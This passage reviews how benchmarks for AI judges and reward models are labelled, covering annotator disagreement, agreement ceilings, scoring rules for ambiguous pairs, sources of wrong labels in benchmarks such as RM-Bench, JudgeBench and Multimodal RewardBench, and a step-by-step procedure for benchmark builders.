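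The final version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, tests how much this matters when a team chooses among judges. Across 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, the judges that agreed best with forced choices performed, in the worst case, 31% worse than the judges chosen with response sets. This happens because people and models resolve the same ambiguity differently. In the example above, a judge that breaks ties in favour of the shorter response would look far worse than one that shares the annotators' preference for longer responses.

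*A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy*, an earlier workshop paper, distinguishes ambiguous instructions from vague ones. Ambiguous instructions lack the context needed to infer what the speaker meant, while vague ones rely on a poorly defined concept such as "stereotype". A benchmark builder can repair an ambiguous instruction by adding context, but must define the concept to repair a vague one.

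### Noise to remove or information to keep

Many teams treat disagreement as noise, taking a majority vote or letting an expert settle the dispute. Some evidence supports this. Weber-Genzel and colleagues' annotators withdrew 15% of their labels. The two experts who re-checked TRUE for Nahum and colleagues resolved most of their differences through discussion. If four in ten people prefer a fluent wrong answer, we can learn something about people from their votes, but not which answer is right. Malik and colleagues avoid the problem in RewardBench 2 by testing mainly for correctness, because they consider preference labels too subjective.

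Researchers who want to keep the disagreement reply that much of it remains after careful review. Being an expert doesn't help someone judge whether a user wanted 53 words about necklaces or 356, so an expert's choice is just one more opinion. Discussion can also produce agreement by wearing down the minority. And if the annotators have similar backgrounds, the majority's view may not reflect what other users would accept, especially on safety.

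When a benchmark scores AI judges as right or wrong, it is better for experts to decide whether a pair has a right answer before deciding what it is. They can settle a dispute about a fact or a calculation even if most annotators disagree with them. But if the dispute is about length, tone or how cautious to be, and the prompt doesn't say what the user wants, there is no basis for a gold label. The votes are still worth keeping, because they show developers which users a response would disappoint.

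### The limit on agreement

If annotators split six to four on a pair, no judge can match a randomly drawn annotator more than 60% of the time. Let p be the share of annotators who prefer response A, and q the probability that the judge picks A. Then

Chance of a match = qp + (1 − q)(1 − p)

If 60% of a large pool of annotators prefer response A and the rest prefer B, a judge that always picks A matches a randomly drawn annotator 60% of the time, and one that always picks B matches 40% of the time. A judge that imitates the annotators by picking A at random 60% of the time matches only 52% of the time, which is also how often two randomly drawn annotators agree. A judge can therefore agree with people more often than they agree with one another by always choosing the more popular response.

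Over a whole benchmark, the limit is the average size of the majority. If half of the pairs are unanimous and half split six to four, the limit is 80%. In AlpacaFarm, where annotators agreed with each other 66% of the time, the limit for a judge is between 66% and 78%. It is 66% if the annotators are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, and 78% if every pair has the same split.

Annotator disagreement limits a judge's score even against a majority label, unless many people vote. If 60% of all annotators prefer A, a panel of three will choose B 35% of the time, and a panel of five will do so 32% of the time. A judge that always picks the more popular response would therefore score about 65% on such pairs when panels of three set the labels.

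The limit applies only to agreement with people. If people split six to four over the answer to a calculation, a judge can still be right every time.

### Scoring ambiguous pairs

Once a team has found the ambiguous pairs, it has to decide what to do with them. The four main options reward different behaviour:

| Rule | What it rewards | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the pair | Being right on clear-cut pairs | How the judge treats divisive prompts |
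| Allow ties | Noticing that neither response is better | Whether annotators were indifferent or strongly divided |
| Use label proportions | Predicting how people split | Whether the minority made a mistake |
| Accept a set of answers | Rejecting unacceptable answers | Preferences among acceptable answers |

Zhang and colleagues recommend dropping divisive items from tests of general ability. Malik and colleagues similarly left subjective and underspecified requests out of the safety section of RewardBench 2. But dropping items because annotators disagree also removes hard pairs. If each annotator has a 40% chance of missing the error in a hard pair, three annotators will split on 72% of those pairs, almost as often as on ambiguous ones. Dropping divisive pairs would also have hidden a bias that Zhang and colleagues found in WildBench, a benchmark that uses a judge to score responses to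 real users' prompts. Among the 50 prompts that their model rated most divisive, 21 paired a complying response with a refusal, and the judge preferred the complying response every time.

Allowing ties works for the indecisive outcomes on JudgeBench where both responses were acceptable. It works less well for strong disagreement, because "tie" implies that nobody has a preference. In 11% of MultiPref's pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2's, some annotators significantly preferred one response and others significantly preferred the other. Reward models also need a rule for how small a gap between rewards counts as a tie, since two rewards are almost never exactly equal, and the choice of rule can change the scores.

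When judges are scored against label proportions, a judge does best by giving A a 60% chance when 60% of annotators prefer it. Proportions keep the most information about the votes, including the mistakes. If A is correct and 40% of annotators overlooked an error in B, a judge that is certain of A will score worse than one that is 60% sure. Proportions also require many labels, because a share estimated from five annotators has a standard error of about 22 percentage points.

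Accepting any answer from a set works badly when both responses in a pair are acceptable, because every judge then gets the point. If 100 of 1,000 pairs are like this, a judge that guesses at random scores 55% on average instead of 50%. The rule becomes useful when the test also includes unacceptable responses.

The Ties subset of RewardBench 2 does this with 102 prompts such as "Name a color of the rainbow", which has seven correct answers and any number of incorrect ones. The score combines two tests. The reward model must rate every correct answer above every incorrect one, and the margin between correct and incorrect answers must be larger than the gap between the highest- and lowest-rated correct answers.

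For example, suppose that "brown" is the only wrong answer:

| | Red | Green | Violet | Brown | Gap among correct answers | Margin over brown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 5.0 | 4.6 | 4.1 | 3.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Model 2 | 5.0 | 4.9 | 4.8 | 3.5 | 0.2 | 1.3 |

Both models pass the first test, but only Model 2 passes the second. Model 1's scores depend more on which colour an answer names than on whether the answer is right. In RLHF, such a reward model would train an assistant to keep answering "red".

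The Ties subset measures something that ordinary accuracy misses. Among the judges that Malik and colleagues tested in 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored higher than GPT-4.1 overall (75.4 vs. 72.3) but much lower on Ties (67.2 vs. 85.4).

But the prompts in Ties have unusually clear correct answers, since nobody disputes that red and green are both colours of the rainbow. On open-ended requests, some acceptable responses are better than others, and a reward model that rewarded them all nearly equally would be of little use for training. A team that wants to apply the same scoring to such requests must first establish which responses are acceptable, and annotators may disagree about that too.

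## Building pairs whose correct answer can be defended

A benchmark builder can avoid many of these disputes by choosing pairs in which one response is better for a reason other people can check. The builder needs a written standard for what counts as better, a difference between the responses that settles the comparison under that standard, and a check that another competent person can repeat with the same result.

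The pair about gold and silver necklaces has none of these. If the prompt had asked for fewer than 100 words, the 53-word response would beat the 356-word one, and anyone could confirm this by counting.

A standard with several parts also needs an order of priority, since a response can follow the instruction and still contain a factual error. Tan and colleagues put following the instruction first, correctness second and style last. If a user asks for the capital of Spain, they rank the response "Barcelona" above "1+1=2", which is true but ignores the question. Not everyone would agree, because only "Barcelona" could mislead the user. But a builder who writes the order down can also give it to the judge, so that the judge applies the same standard as the people who labeled the pair.

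### How earlier benchmarks made labels objective

Zeng and colleagues built LLMBar around a single standard, whether a response follows the instruction. For 100 of its 419 pairs, they sampled existing preference data and read every sampled pair. If neither response was objectively better or the label was wrong, they edited the pair, or discarded it if editing was too difficult.

The other 319 pairs are adversarial, meaning the worse response is meant to look good. Most of them went through a failure screen. Four judges based on ChatGPT compared the responses in both orders, and Zeng and colleagues dropped the pair if most of the eight verdicts matched the intended label. Such a screen raises the share of wrong labels, so the manual check that followed had more errors to catch than a check of a random sample would have.

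Authors who had not curated the benchmark labeled 80 random pairs, with two people labeling each pair. They agreed on 18 of the 20 ordinary pairs and 57 of the 60 adversarial ones, or 94% overall. This was far above the 63% agreement in MT-Bench and is good evidence that most of the pairs have a clear answer.

The annotators' agreement is weaker evidence that the labels are right, because two annotators can agree with each other and not with the label. They also had to pick a response, even if a pair was ambiguous. They disagreed on five of the 80 pairs, which is about as many as we would expect if 10 pairs were ambiguous and they picked at random on those.

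JudgeBench relies on answer keys instead of agreement between people. For its knowledge questions, Tan and colleagues drew 100 questions from each of 14 subjects in MMLU-Pro, a collection of college-level exam questions. GPT-4o gave both a correct and an incorrect response to only 347 of the 1,400 questions, and the researchers kept 11 of these per subject, or 154 in all. Across the whole benchmark, correct responses average 562 tokens (short chunks of text) and incorrect ones 561, so a judge can't do well by favouring the longer response.

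Li and colleagues later re-checked the disputed JudgeBench labels blind and upheld nearly all of those they could settle, which is the nearest thing the benchmark has to an agreement figure.

In *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses*, Kamoi, Das and colleagues (2024) worked in the opposite direction, choosing the standard first and then designing tasks to suit it. Their benchmark, ReaLMistake, has 900 single responses, each labeled as containing an error or not. They count only four kinds of error: invalid reasoning, a broken requirement, a conflict with the supplied text, and a false statement of fact. They avoided tasks such as summarization because people can't judge objectively whether a summary includes the important points.

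In one of the three tasks, a model writes a math problem that meets requirements such as including a certain phrase or using only whole numbers. In another, it checks each part of a claim against a piece of evidence. In the third, it answers a factual question or explains that the question contains a mistake. The responses came from GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B, both released in 2023.

Fourteen faculty members and graduate students spent about 90 hours on the labels, or six minutes per response. One person labeled each response and a second verified the label. They dropped only 3.8% of the responses, either because the verdict was subjective or because the error was of another kind, such as bad grammar.

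Experts then labeled a sample of 210 responses and reached an average F1 of 95.7. F1 combines the share of flagged responses that contain an error with the share of errors that the annotator flagged. The experts' F1 was 99.4 on responses by Llama 2, the weaker model, and 92.0 on responses by GPT-4. They missed 18% of the labeled errors in GPT-4's responses to mathematics problems. The same procedure would probably give a lower F1 with the models of 2026, because people find it easier to agree about a weak model's mistakes.

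### Why careful rules still produce wrong labels

Land and Bikel read the items their statistical method had flagged, many from benchmarks with rules like these, and traced the bad labels to three causes.

The most common problem is a construction rule that rewards the letter of the task over its intent. In the RM-Bench pair about powers of three, the rule labels the response without an added error as better, so it favours a one-sentence description of a trick over the working program that the user asked for. Format checks can go wrong in a similar way. If a user asks for a product description that uses the word "durable" three times, a word-counting program will pass a response that tacks "durable, durable, durable" onto the end. That response may then be labelled better than a well-written description that uses the word twice.

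In the RM-Bench case, the builder could have kept the rule by giving both responses the same length and format. The added error would then be the only difference, so the label would be easy to defend.

The second cause is an error in the source dataset. Dataset builders rarely revise labels after release, and later benchmarks copy them. Errors in GSM8K and MMLU-Pro have spread this way. The problem about the hawk's prey reached JudgeBench with MMLU-Pro's wrong answer, even though Tan and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini double-check the grading. They gave GPT-4o-mini the dataset's answer, so it was unlikely to notice when that answer was wrong.

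To find such errors, someone has to solve the question without looking at the answer key. Correcting the source isn't enough, because existing copies still contain the error.

The third cause is an item with no single best answer. In one RM-Bench problem, triangle ABC has an angle of 93° at A and an exterior angle of 130° at B, and the task is to find the angle at C. An exterior angle equals the sum of the two opposite interior angles, so the answer is 130° − 93° = 37°. The chosen response is a short paragraph that gives 37°, and the rejected one is a series of numbered steps in mathematical typesetting. Land and Bikel count the pair among those without a defensible label. If both responses reach 37°, they differ only in presentation, and the user stated no preference about that.

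A builder can prevent many such cases by checking the rejected response as carefully as the chosen one. The builder must be able to show that the chosen response is right and say what is wrong with the rejected one.

### Recent practice and the errors it leaves

People check or set the labels in three newer benchmarks, which cover areas where an answer key is often not enough. *LEGALREWARDBENCH* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) covers legal tasks in Chinese, from recalling statutes to drafting indictments. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) covers long reports that AI systems write after searching the web. *Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) covers responses to prompts that include an image.

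| Benchmark | Test items | Source of the labels | Human check |
|---|---|---|---|
| LegalRewardBench | 1,331 pairs | Automatic scores, mostly based on rubrics | One annotator per pair must confirm the preference |
| DeepResearch RewardBench | 160 pairs, 171 sets of three or four reports | AI scores based on rubrics | PhD-level annotators remove items where they diverge completely from the AI |
| Multimodal RewardBench | 5,211 pairs | Expert votes for 2,421 pairs, source datasets for 2,790 | Three experts vote on each of the 2,421 |

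For LegalRewardBench, annotators with legal training used reference answers to write rubrics, which list the points a good response should cover. A program or an AI model then scored the responses, and the team made pairs in which the chosen response scored at least 10% higher. People also compared 5% of the pairs in a double-blind test. They agreed with one another on 79% of these, or 84% without ties, and agreed with the automatic preference about as often.

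Two annotators who each err independently on 11% of pairs will disagree on 20%, so far fewer than a fifth of the labels may be wrong. The benchmark also keeps a pair only if the automatic score and an annotator favour the same response. If the automatic score is wrong on 15% of candidate pairs and the annotator errs independently on 11%, about 2% of the remaining labels will be wrong. The true share could be higher, because the annotator and the scoring model use the same rubric, and any mistake in it will affect both.

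Agreement also ranged from 65% on legal analysis to 96% on drafting, though the 5% sample includes few pairs in each category. With about 67 pairs in total, even an overall agreement rate of 80% has a 95% interval of roughly 69% to 88%.

The best judge on the benchmark, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 86.9%, so it disagreed with the labels less often than the annotators disagreed with one another. Its failures are therefore weak evidence of poor judgment until somebody re-checks them. Some may come from missing information. When Huang and colleagues showed the judge the reference answers, its score rose to 91.8%. On tasks that involve a decision, such as predicting a court's sentence, its score rose from 87.5% to 96.1%, which removed about two-thirds of its failures there. Courts have discretion over sentences, so a competent lawyer who sees only the facts may not be able to tell which prediction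 is closer to the actual sentence.

The rule for choosing research reports is nearly the opposite of the legal one. Liu and colleagues wanted difficult comparisons, so they kept pairs of reports whose scores were within 10 points out of 100 for one source of tasks and within 30 for the other. They also kept the lengths within 10% of each other to stop judges from relying on length.

Close scores make a pair harder to judge, but they also make its label less reliable. Suppose an AI model's score for each report is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 3 points. If one report is truly 10 points better, the scores will put the two in the wrong order about 1% of the time. If it is only 2 points better, this rises to 32%.

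Liu and colleagues reduced this risk by requiring consistent scores. For one source, at least three of the four component scores had to give the same order as the average. For the other, they had a second AI model score the reports and kept only those where the two models agreed. But agreement between models can reflect a shared preference. The human check removed only the items where people completely disagreed with the AI, so near-ties may well remain.

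Discarding disputed pairs has another drawback, which affects the legal benchmark too. Suppose the scoring model overrates reports with long lists of citations. Annotators will overrule it on pairs where the report with more citations is worse, and the builder will discard those pairs. A judge with the same bias would fail on those pairs, so the finished benchmark will overstate that judge's accuracy. Correcting the label and keeping the pair would avoid this.

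Yasunaga and colleagues had three experts vote on each response, at $250 an hour. When the experts compared two responses, the team dropped the pair if all three gave different answers or most called it a tie. In early trials, all three agreed on whether a response was correct only 61% of the time. Some had marked responses down over unclear details, such as whether a liquid on a garage floor was water or oil. After the team told them to look for major errors and omissions, the figure rose to 75%.

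If the experts err independently, 61% unanimity implies that each is wrong about 15% of the time and the majority about 6%. At 75% unanimity, those rates fall to about 9% and 2%. Part of the gain, though, comes from the more lenient standard. The judges under test received a general comparison prompt taken from RewardBench, so a judge that rejects a response over a small flaw could lose the point for being stricter than the experts.

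For questions about specialist knowledge and mathematics, the experts also read the reasoning behind each correct answer. They found flaws in 40% of these responses, which the team then removed. Other benchmarks that label responses by their final answer, including most of JudgeBench, may therefore contain pairs in which the chosen response reached the right answer by luck or through two mistakes that cancel out. Such a label is defensible if the standard is a correct final answer, but not if the judge has to decide which response reasons better.

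The largest remaining risk in Multimodal RewardBench is in the 54% of pairs that kept labels from their source datasets without a new vote. In 300 of these, the chosen response is the original LaTeX code for an image of a formula, table or algorithm. A model's response counts as wrong if the image it produces scores below 0.7 for similarity to the original, so a table with the right contents but an unusual layout could be marked wrong. Another 654 pairs test which of two equally correct or equally incorrect responses people prefer. The experts' vote on these pairs doesn't show that choosing the other response is a mistake.

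### Hard pairs by failure or by design

A builder also has to decide how to make the pairs hard. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* takes two hard subsets from the same project, so readers can compare two methods.

The full set has 2,092 pairs based on questions about medicine, law, science, mathematics, logical fallacies and common misconceptions. GPT-4o expanded the correct answer to each question into a short explanation, then wrote a version with one of four types of planted error: an invented fact, reversed logic, an overly broad claim or a missing qualification. It also rated how subtle each error was and rewrote those that were too obvious. Most judges scored above 90% on most measures, which made it hard to tell them apart.

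The first hard subset contains the 245 pairs on which at least one of the seven judges was wrong. Selecting pairs by failure tends to raise the share of wrong labels, and it ties the scores to the particular judges used to select them. Suppose one of the seven fails 25 pairs. All 25 are in the subset, so its score there is 89.8%. An eighth judge also fails 25 pairs, but all seven others got 10 of these right. Only the other 15 are in the subset, so the eighth judge scores 93.9% there, although it is no more accurate overall.

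For the same reason, the subset can't change the ranking of the original seven judges if it counts failures the same way as the full set. It includes all of each judge's failures, so only the gaps between scores change, growing by a factor of about 8.5.

The second subset has 139 pairs that Gemini 2.5 Pro made harder by rewriting both responses. Judges' verdicts were not used to choose the pairs. This avoids testing judges on pairs chosen because those same judges failed them, which would be circular, and it avoids the concentration of wrong labels that such selection causes.

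It doesn't make the labels right, because the pairs still depend on the source datasets, which include GSM8K and MMLU, and on the planted error being a real error. When a model rewrites both responses, it can accidentally repair the flawed one or damage the good one. Gemini 2.5 Pro is also one of the seven judges. With 139 pairs, a score of 80% has a margin of error of nearly 7 points.

The labels for missing qualifications deserve a blind re-check. Judges that are better at noticing invented facts tend to be worse at noticing omissions, with a rank correlation of −0.86, where −1 would be a complete reversal. Selecting pairs because judges failed them can't fully explain this, since on the subset built by design, the two judges most sensitive to omissions are among the bottom three overall. Stronger judges may overlook omissions, but they may also consider some of the missing qualifications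 unimportant, in which case those labels are contestable.

### The cost of requiring agreement

Whichever method a builder uses, the simplest way to get defensible labels is to keep only the pairs that people agree on, but this removes hard pairs along with ambiguous ones.

Suppose a builder has 1,000 candidate pairs and keeps those on which three annotators all agree. Each annotator mislabels 5% of easy pairs and 30% of hard ones, and picks at random on ambiguous ones.

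| | Candidates | Kept | Share of candidates kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 700 | 600 | 86% |
| Hard | 200 | 74 | 37% |
| Ambiguous | 100 | 25 | 25% |

The rule removes three-quarters of the ambiguous pairs, but also nearly two-thirds of the hard ones, which now make up only 11% of the benchmark. All three annotators are wrong on about 7% of the hard pairs it keeps.

Builders can also exclude tasks that are hard to check before annotation starts. Kamoi and colleagues left out tasks that need expert knowledge or involve very long texts, because annotators and users of the benchmark would struggle to check the responses. Their tasks need only high-school mathematics and facts from Wikipedia. But GPT-4 still made errors in more than 60% of its responses, and as a judge the same model caught fewer than half of them. So a pair that people can check easily isn't necessarily easy for a judge.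 However, a benchmark restricted in this way can't show how well judges handle a legal brief or a proof that takes an expert an hour to verify.

For such material, a builder can ask for agreement on the reason for a label instead of on the first impression. Few people would work out how far the hawk's prey falls, but many could follow the straight-line argument against the marked answer. Annotators therefore decide twice, first without help and then after reading a short explanation of the decisive difference:

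| Without the explanation | With the explanation | Likely type of pair |
|---|---|---|
| Most choose the marked response | They keep their choice | Easy |
| They split, or most choose the other response | Nearly all accept the label | Hard |
| Most choose the other response | They keep their choice and can explain it | Mislabeled |
| They split | They still split | Ambiguous |

Because anchoring can bias the second decision, the builder should mix in decoys, which are plausible but wrong explanations that favour the worse response. If annotators accept many decoys, their agreement with the real explanations is weak evidence that those explanations are correct, and the pairs need annotators with more expertise.

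This procedure takes more work than a vote, because somebody has to write the explanations and annotators have to read each pair twice. A builder with a small budget can reserve it for the pairs where the annotators' first decisions disagreed.

### A procedure for builders

The order of the steps matters, because a mistake in the standard or the source affects every later one.

1. **Write the standard.** Say what makes a response better, in order of priority, and how to treat small errors, missing details and unrequested extras. Give judges and annotators the same text.
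2. **Check the source.** Have qualified people solve a random sample of the questions without seeing the key. Look for published corrections to the source dataset, and record the identifier of every question taken from it.
3. **Name the decisive difference.** For each pair, write one or two sentences on what is wrong with the rejected response and why that matters under the standard. If nobody can write them, change the pair or drop it.
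4. **Remove competing differences.** Match the responses in length, format and completeness, unless the standard covers these. Check that the chosen response has no serious flaw of its own.
5. **Make pairs hard by design.** Use subtler errors, longer arguments or more specialised material. If a failure screen is unavoidable, use models that will not appear in the results and have people re-check every pair that survives.
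6. **Collect blind decisions.** Ask at least two qualified people to judge each pair without the label or any model's verdict. Allow indecisive outcomes.
7. **Settle the splits with reasons.** Show annotators the explanations, with decoys among them, and sort the pairs into easy, hard, mislabeled and ambiguous. Correct the mislabeled pairs instead of dropping them, and move the ambiguous ones to a separate set.
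8. **Publish the evidence.** Release the individual votes and the explanations along with the labels. Report agreement for each category, and say how many pairs were dropped and why.
9. **Correct the labels in numbered versions.** Let users report suspect pairs, and have people re-check these blind, together with a random sample of pairs that nobody has disputed. For each change, record the old label, the new one, the reason and the date. Keep the old versions available, and re-score earlier judges whenever a new one comes out. If a new version changes 30 labels out of 1,000, a judge's score can move by up to three points without any change in the judge, so every published score needs a version number. Send the corrections to the maintainers of the source dataset and of any benchmark that has copied the pairs.
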